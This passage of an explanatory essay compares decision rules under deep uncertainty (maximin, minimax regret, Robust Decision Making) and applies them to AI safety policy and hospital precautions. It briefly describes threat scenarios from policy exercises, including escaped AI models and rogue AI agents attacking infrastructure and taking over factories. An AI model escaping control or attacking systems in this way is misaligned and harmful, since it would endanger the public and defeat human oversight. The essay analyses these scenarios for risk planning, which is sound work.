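Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can protect only the village. Protecting it makes the first successful attack much larger, but you should obviously do it. They accept this when the later attacks are certain, but point out that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. On their numbers, the town's response would outweigh the 2,000 deaths if it lowered the chance of the two later attacks by about half a percentage point.

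The argument depends on whether a small failure makes a larger one less likely. Unlike the climber, whose fall ends her climb, AI companies can continue after a failure. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one reason for his call to slow down, but companies kept developing more powerful models. If early failures change little, withholding safety measures adds small disasters without doing much to prevent the large one.

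In a discussion of *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that many safety advocates mainly want a pause. A pause is more like asking the climber to come down than handing her chalk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

They also exempt ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments and labelling hospital medications, because these don't make anything more dangerous later. The hospital engineer's dosing checks are exempt for the same reason. The safety researcher should ask what the company will do if a new safeguard works. If it will release the same model with fewer faults, the safeguard is probably worth building. If it will use the safeguard to justify training a much more powerful model that nobody knows how to stop, the researcher's work may increase the danger.

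## How can you choose when no probability can be trusted?

The hospital engineer can estimate the chance of a dosing fault from the records of similar programs, but estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are far less reliable. Without a reliable probability, the engineer has no good way to calculate the expected value of a precaution against such a catastrophe.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can put a reliable probability on each outcome, as a casino can with roulette. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is harder still, because people can't even list everything that might go wrong. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like. People have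 no comparable knowledge of the harm that advanced AI could do.

Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Several decision rules don't need probabilities, but they can lead to different choices.

### Three rules on one table

Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on precautions against AI accidents. It considers a mild future, in which AI causes little trouble, and a severe one. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

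| Option | Mild future | Severe future | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the risk | 10 | −100 | −100 | 70 |
| Moderate precautions | 8 | −40 | −40 | 10 |
| Everything on precaution | −5 | −30 | −30 | 15 |

Maximin, the formal version of "prepare for the worst", is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. Here that means spending everything on precaution, because the worst result is then −30, rather than −40 or −100. The government gives up 13 points in the mild future to gain 10 in the severe one, and would do so even if the severe future were extremely unlikely.

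Minimax regret compares each result with the best available in the same future. If the government ignores the risk and the future is severe, it gets −100 when it could have had −30, so its regret is 70. Moderate precautions have a regret of 2 in the mild future and 10 in the severe one. Their largest regret is the smallest among the three options, so they are the choice under this rule.

Expected value needs only a rough probability. If the severe future has probability p, the three options are worth 10 − 110p, 8 − 48p and −5 − 25p. Moderate precautions are best for any p between about 3% and 57%. A minister who thinks the probability is 5% and an adviser who thinks it is 50% can therefore agree on what to do.

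Minimax regret looks sensible here, but it also depends on extreme cases. A commenter on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* objected that following the rule can mean giving up large gains, or ignoring bad outcomes that are much more likely. Leaving out the least likely futures would help, but the commenter thought any cut-off would be arbitrary.

### A future that nobody can change

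If we add a hopeless future, worth −1,000 whatever the government does, the worst result of every option becomes −1,000, so maximin can no longer rank them. The regret in that future is zero for all three options, because they all do equally badly there. Minimax regret therefore still favours moderate precautions. The hopeless future also cancels out when we compare expected values, as an unavoidable loss did in the earlier example of two projects.

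A defender of maximin could break the tie by comparing the next-worst results, which would again favour spending everything on precaution. But this tie-break sets the hopeless future aside, and it works only if the results there are exactly equal. If ignoring the risk makes the hopeless future worth −999, because people enjoy the money before the end, maximin favours ignoring the risk, even though this loses 70 points in the severe future.

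It is therefore more useful to prepare for the worst outcome that preparation could substantially change than for the worst outcome possible. "Prepare for the worst" gives no guidance when nobody can affect the worst outcome, and bad guidance when people can affect it only slightly.

### What follows from "nobody knows"?

According to The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no one knows whether artificial general intelligence is possible, or whether humans could control or survive it. Some people conclude from such statements that everything will be fine, and others that we should act as if disaster were certain.

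Not knowing the probability of the severe future doesn't justify either ignoring the risk or spending everything on precaution. With the invented figures, ignoring the risk is best only if that probability is below about 3%, and spending everything is best only if it is above 57%. Someone who says that nobody knows the probability cannot also claim to know that it falls in either range.

A better argument for caution adds a premise about costs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider the view that preparing too little for powerful AI costs more than preparing too much. If such AI doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s still has skilled staff and better ways to test AI systems. But they warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending on safety. Premature rules also have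 costs that are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. (AI models drafted most of the report, which its human authors checked and revised.)

### Robust Decision Making

Some staff at the RAND Corporation built computer simulations of combat. In 1982, as British ships sailed towards the Falkland Islands, sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered how useful such insight was.

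One answer is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed around 2000. Analysts use a model to find out under what conditions a plan would fail, without having to predict which future will happen. They look for a robust option, which does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when uncertainty is deep, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

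Suppose the government official wants companies to hear about an escaped AI model before it reaches them. The official would go through four steps:

1. **Propose an option.** Companies must report an escape to the official's office within seven days, and the office then warns everyone else.
2. **Run it through many futures.** An escaped model might take 1, 5 or 20 days to reach a second company, and the office might receive 10, 100 or 1,000 reports a month. That makes nine combinations. The office can read 200 reports a month, so the rule works in only two of them, where the model takes 20 days and the office can keep up.
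3. **Find where it fails.** Some warnings come too late because the deadline is too long, and others because the office has too many reports to read.
4. **Revise it and test it again.** The official shortens the deadline, then looks at what still goes wrong.

The table shows several rounds of revision.

| Rule | Futures in which the warning arrives in time |
|---|---|
| Report within seven days | 2 of 9 |
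| Report within three days | 4 of 9 |
| Report within three days, and the office reads urgent reports first | 6 of 9 |
| The same, and companies also warn each other immediately | 9 of 9 |

The last rule succeeds in every future only because the official assumes that companies notice an escape and act on it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If the official also allows for companies that miss the signs, there are 18 futures, and the rule fails in nine. The official might next revise the rule to pay for outside monitoring.

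Real studies use far more futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) describes an early one in which David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated people and firms choosing between energy technologies and selected 1,611 plausible futures to represent a much larger set. They identified the five uncertain factors that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as those factors varied. The combination could beat a tax alone if people had different preferences and either they learned about a technology by using it or it became cheaper as more of them adopted it. The last step of the method is to search the full range of possibilities for futures that contradict the recommendation.

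People who disagree about subsidies can use such a result to see which facts they need to argue about. The method also encourages plans that can change. The official might start with a three-day deadline and commit to switching to a one-day deadline if a model ever spreads within three days. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting such triggers for reconsidering a plan, but doubt that the response should be automatic. They point out that AI systems have already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

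### Is "good enough" good enough?

People who use these methods often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives a satisfactory result across the widest range of futures or probability estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two challenges to it.

One problem is that the decision rule may rely on hidden probabilities. A reporting rule that works in six of nine futures seems to have a two-thirds chance of success, but that is true only if all nine are equally likely. If escaped models nearly always spread within a day, the reporting rule will almost never work.

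Counting probability estimates instead of futures may not solve the problem. In the government's table, moderate precautions are best for about 53% of the possible values of p. But if we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, their average gives the severe future a probability of 50% after all. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If the evidence doesn't support any exact probability, then none of the estimates is the true one, and counting them is different from saying how likely each is to be true. They admit that this reply doesn't work for futures, since exactly one of them will happen.

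The official can partly avoid the problem by using the list of failures and ignoring the score. Knowing that a rule fails if a model spreads within a day is useful, however likely that is. But the official still has to judge roughly how likely a failure is before deciding whether a costly fix is worthwhile.

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough". The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing as a way to end a search. A house buyer who takes the first suitable house doesn't have to view fifty more. In Robust Decision Making, however, people often have all the options available to compare from the start. Satisficing might then lead them to accept a climate policy that meets its target even though another policy does better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating a satisfactory result as a minimum requirement, then using other grounds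 to choose among the options that meet it.

Mogensen and Thorstad also use voting to argue for accepting options that are "good enough". They treat each value of p as a voter. If each votes only for its favourite option, moderate precautions win with 53% of the vote, against 43% for spending everything on precaution. But if the government draws up two slightly different versions of the moderate plan that split its votes evenly, each gets about 27%, and spending everything on precaution wins. If voters can approve every option they find good enough, the two versions don't take votes from each other. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge, though, that some other voting method that doesn't need a "good enough" threshold might be better still.

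The result can depend on the threshold. If any payoff above −50 is good enough, moderate precautions and spending everything on precaution both pass in the mild and the severe future. If the threshold is −35, only spending everything passes in both futures.

Analysts usually define "good enough" as low regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold because regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes shutting down every large AI system, which is worth −60 in the mild future and 0 in the severe one. Its largest regret is 70, so minimax regret does not favour it. But adding it to the list raises the largest regret of moderate precautions to 40 and of spending everything to 30. The government would switch from moderate precautions to spending everything because of a proposal it rejects.

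Mogensen and Thorstad's other reason is that we would call it a catastrophe if runaway warming were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, even if we had just learned that nobody could prevent it. In the government's hopeless future, every option has zero regret and so counts as a success, whereas with a fixed threshold of −50 every option fails. The options rank the same either way, but only the fixed threshold shows that the government has no acceptable option in that future, which is a reason to look for one.

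Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion about robust satisficing. They note that these methods are too new to have a track record on long-term policy, so the case for them still rests mainly on argument.

### Writing catastrophe stories and pricing them

Any test against many futures misses dangers nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to find more of them, based on an exercise American insurers already do. A government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario, a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind.

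In their version, an agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their figures with data on real events, publishes the result and writes another story. Each round gets people to imagine an event they hadn't imagined before.

Suppose an event happens once a century on average and does $50 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of the event will, on average, count $0.1 billion of that annual loss and miss $0.4 billion.

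Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, because a writer who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing is a poor judge of how likely it is. They also consider what happens if anxiety leads the people involved to overestimate a disaster so much that a regulator bans something useful.

This division of labour deals better with missing events than with missing probabilities. The underwriters have no real losses to check their figures against. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in estimating damage but assume that these average out to zero. Detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are, so the estimated frequencies may all be too high. After working through dozens of stories, the analyst may also become overconfident and forget that the worst event may be one nobody has written down. But the official could still use the stories, without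 the prices, as extra futures in which to test a reporting rule.

### AI policies tested against several futures

Studies of AI policy have begun to borrow these ideas, mostly without the large simulations. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) finds that none of the major governance frameworks systematically simulates the effects of its rules. The European Union based its AI Act on consultation, legal analysis and an impact assessment, but did not simulate how companies might adapt to it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes testing strategies in thousands of generated scenarios.

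For *AI Preparedness*, the European think tank CFG had evaluators judge more than 40 policy options against five futures, in which AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, countries cooperate after an incident, or AI automates its own improvement. CFG kept 20 options, including hiring AI experts into government, strengthening cyber defence and making it easier to build data centres.

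None of the five futures, as CFG summarises them, ends in catastrophe, so an option that speeds up AI development could pass the test even if it would make a catastrophe more likely. CFG also says that the 20 options work as a system, and that carrying out only some may not produce even partial results. By its own ratings, one of the most urgent options, a unified European capital market, has poor political prospects. A stricter test would include a future in which governments adopt only half the list.

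RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) tested responses to a loss of control more directly. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers in four two-hour exercises. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

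The participants' preferred responses conflicted, because an attack by China would call for military preparations against China, whereas a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to contain it. But the participants also found "no-regret" responses that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure from further attacks and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, so the country would need backup systems and a plan beforehand.

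Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they depend on when powerful AI arrives. Learning to evaluate AI systems is useful for governments whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it may arrive soon. Waiting to see how workers fare assumes there will be time to respond. Even some policies that suit most dates may fail if powerful AI comes within a few years, because they would take too long to set up.

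Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate too much on prevention. Even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and companies, cloud providers and governments may then be discussing their responses for the first time. Mengesha proposes a public register of scenarios, for which each organisation would file an "if-then" plan stating what would make it act and what it would do. People who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still exchange these plans. Organisations that don't follow their plans would face a penalty, such as losing a deposit, because it is easy to make a promise without intending to keep it.

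Another approach is to keep options open. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, while preserving as many long-term choices as possible. Bullock (2026) rejects both leaving AI companies largely alone and restricting their models until the companies prove them safe. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep options open. But a government can lose options by waiting, because companies may meanwhile do things that it cannot reverse.

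### Who chooses the futures?

These methods avoid choosing one forecast, but someone still has to choose which futures to consider, and a vivid story can influence that choice. Suppose an adviser who has just watched *The Terminator* adds the film's future to the government's table, worth −400 if the government has spent everything on precaution and −500 otherwise. The largest regret from moderate precautions rises from 10 to 100, while the largest regret from spending everything stays at 15, so minimax regret now favours spending everything.

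This result doesn't depend on the probability of the film future. With the invented probability of 0.002 from the earlier film example, the extra 100 points would add only 0.2 to the expected value of spending everything. A rule that doesn't use probabilities can therefore give a story more influence than a forecast would. But leaving out every severe future makes ignoring the risk look wise.

RAND's exercise was a vivid story, called "Robot Insurgency", in which AI agents take over factories. Its no-regret responses would be useful even if nothing like that story happened, because they would also help against human hackers. The participants also wanted to understand a rogue AI's "psychology", but the value of doing so depends much more on the story.

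It helps to describe futures by what stops working, such as "the monitoring fails for a week", instead of by who causes the harm. People who think the danger is exaggerated and people who think it is neglected should both be able to add futures. Analysts can then leave out one future at a time to see whether the recommendation changes. If it depends on a single future, they have to defend including that future, which usually means saying something about how likely it is.

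### Which precautions should the hospital take?

The engineer can now test precautions for the medication program without settling on a p(doom). *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a similar approach for public bodies, with different levels of control for different risks, several layers of protection, and regular revision. It concludes that good governance cannot depend on a single forecast of AI progress.

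The table compares measures in three futures. In the ordinary one, the program sometimes lists the wrong dose. In the second, attackers take control of the purchased model. In the severe one, AI agents spread through hospitals, power grids and communications.

| Measure | Wrong doses | Compromised model | Widespread attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests of drug names and doses | Prevents many | Little help | No help |
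| Logs stored outside the program | Show which patients to check | Show what the model changed | Help only if a copy is offline |
| Releasing each update to one ward first | Limits the harm | Keeps a bad update off other wards | Little help |
| Incident reports | Warn other hospitals | Warn them and the supplier | Help while communications work |
| Access only to the records it needs | Little help | Limits theft and damage | Some help |
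| Printed medication lists | Let nurses spot errors | Keep treatment going | Keep treatment going |

None of these measures would help if everyone died, so that future has no column.

Some measures that help in one future do harm in another. Automatic updates correct ordinary faults quickly, but they could also put a compromised model on every ward at once. Sending updates to one ward first is slower but safer. A remote off switch is convenient, but an attacker could use it to shut down the program in every hospital. Some participants in RAND's exercises wanted shutdown switches built physically into machines, and a switch that staff can reach may be the better choice for the hospital.

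Suppose the engineer has five days. Spending them all on testing would prevent three wrong doses over the next year on average. Spending two days on testing and three on logs, staged releases and printed lists would prevent 2.4. But if the hospital's network failed for a day, the printed lists would also prevent 20 missed or wrong doses. The mixed plan therefore prevents more errors on average if the chance of such a failure during the year is above 0.6/20, or 3%.

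The hospital can estimate that chance from its own records, because networks fail for ordinary reasons, such as a power cut or a botched repair. In Knight's terms, this is risk rather than uncertainty. If the network fails for a day about once every four years, the mixed plan prevents about 2.4 + 0.25 × 20 = 7.4 wrong or missed doses a year, compared with three for testing alone. The printed lists would also help in an AI attack, but the engineer can justify them without knowing how likely an attack is.

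The case for a much larger precaution might depend on the severe future. For example, the hospital could pay for a complete second computer system that can run for a year without the internet. An ordinary day-long network failure wouldn't justify the cost, so the engineer would have to argue that a long attack is likely enough. The hospital's managers should then ask how likely such an attack must be for the system to be worth buying, and what else would protect patients for the same money.
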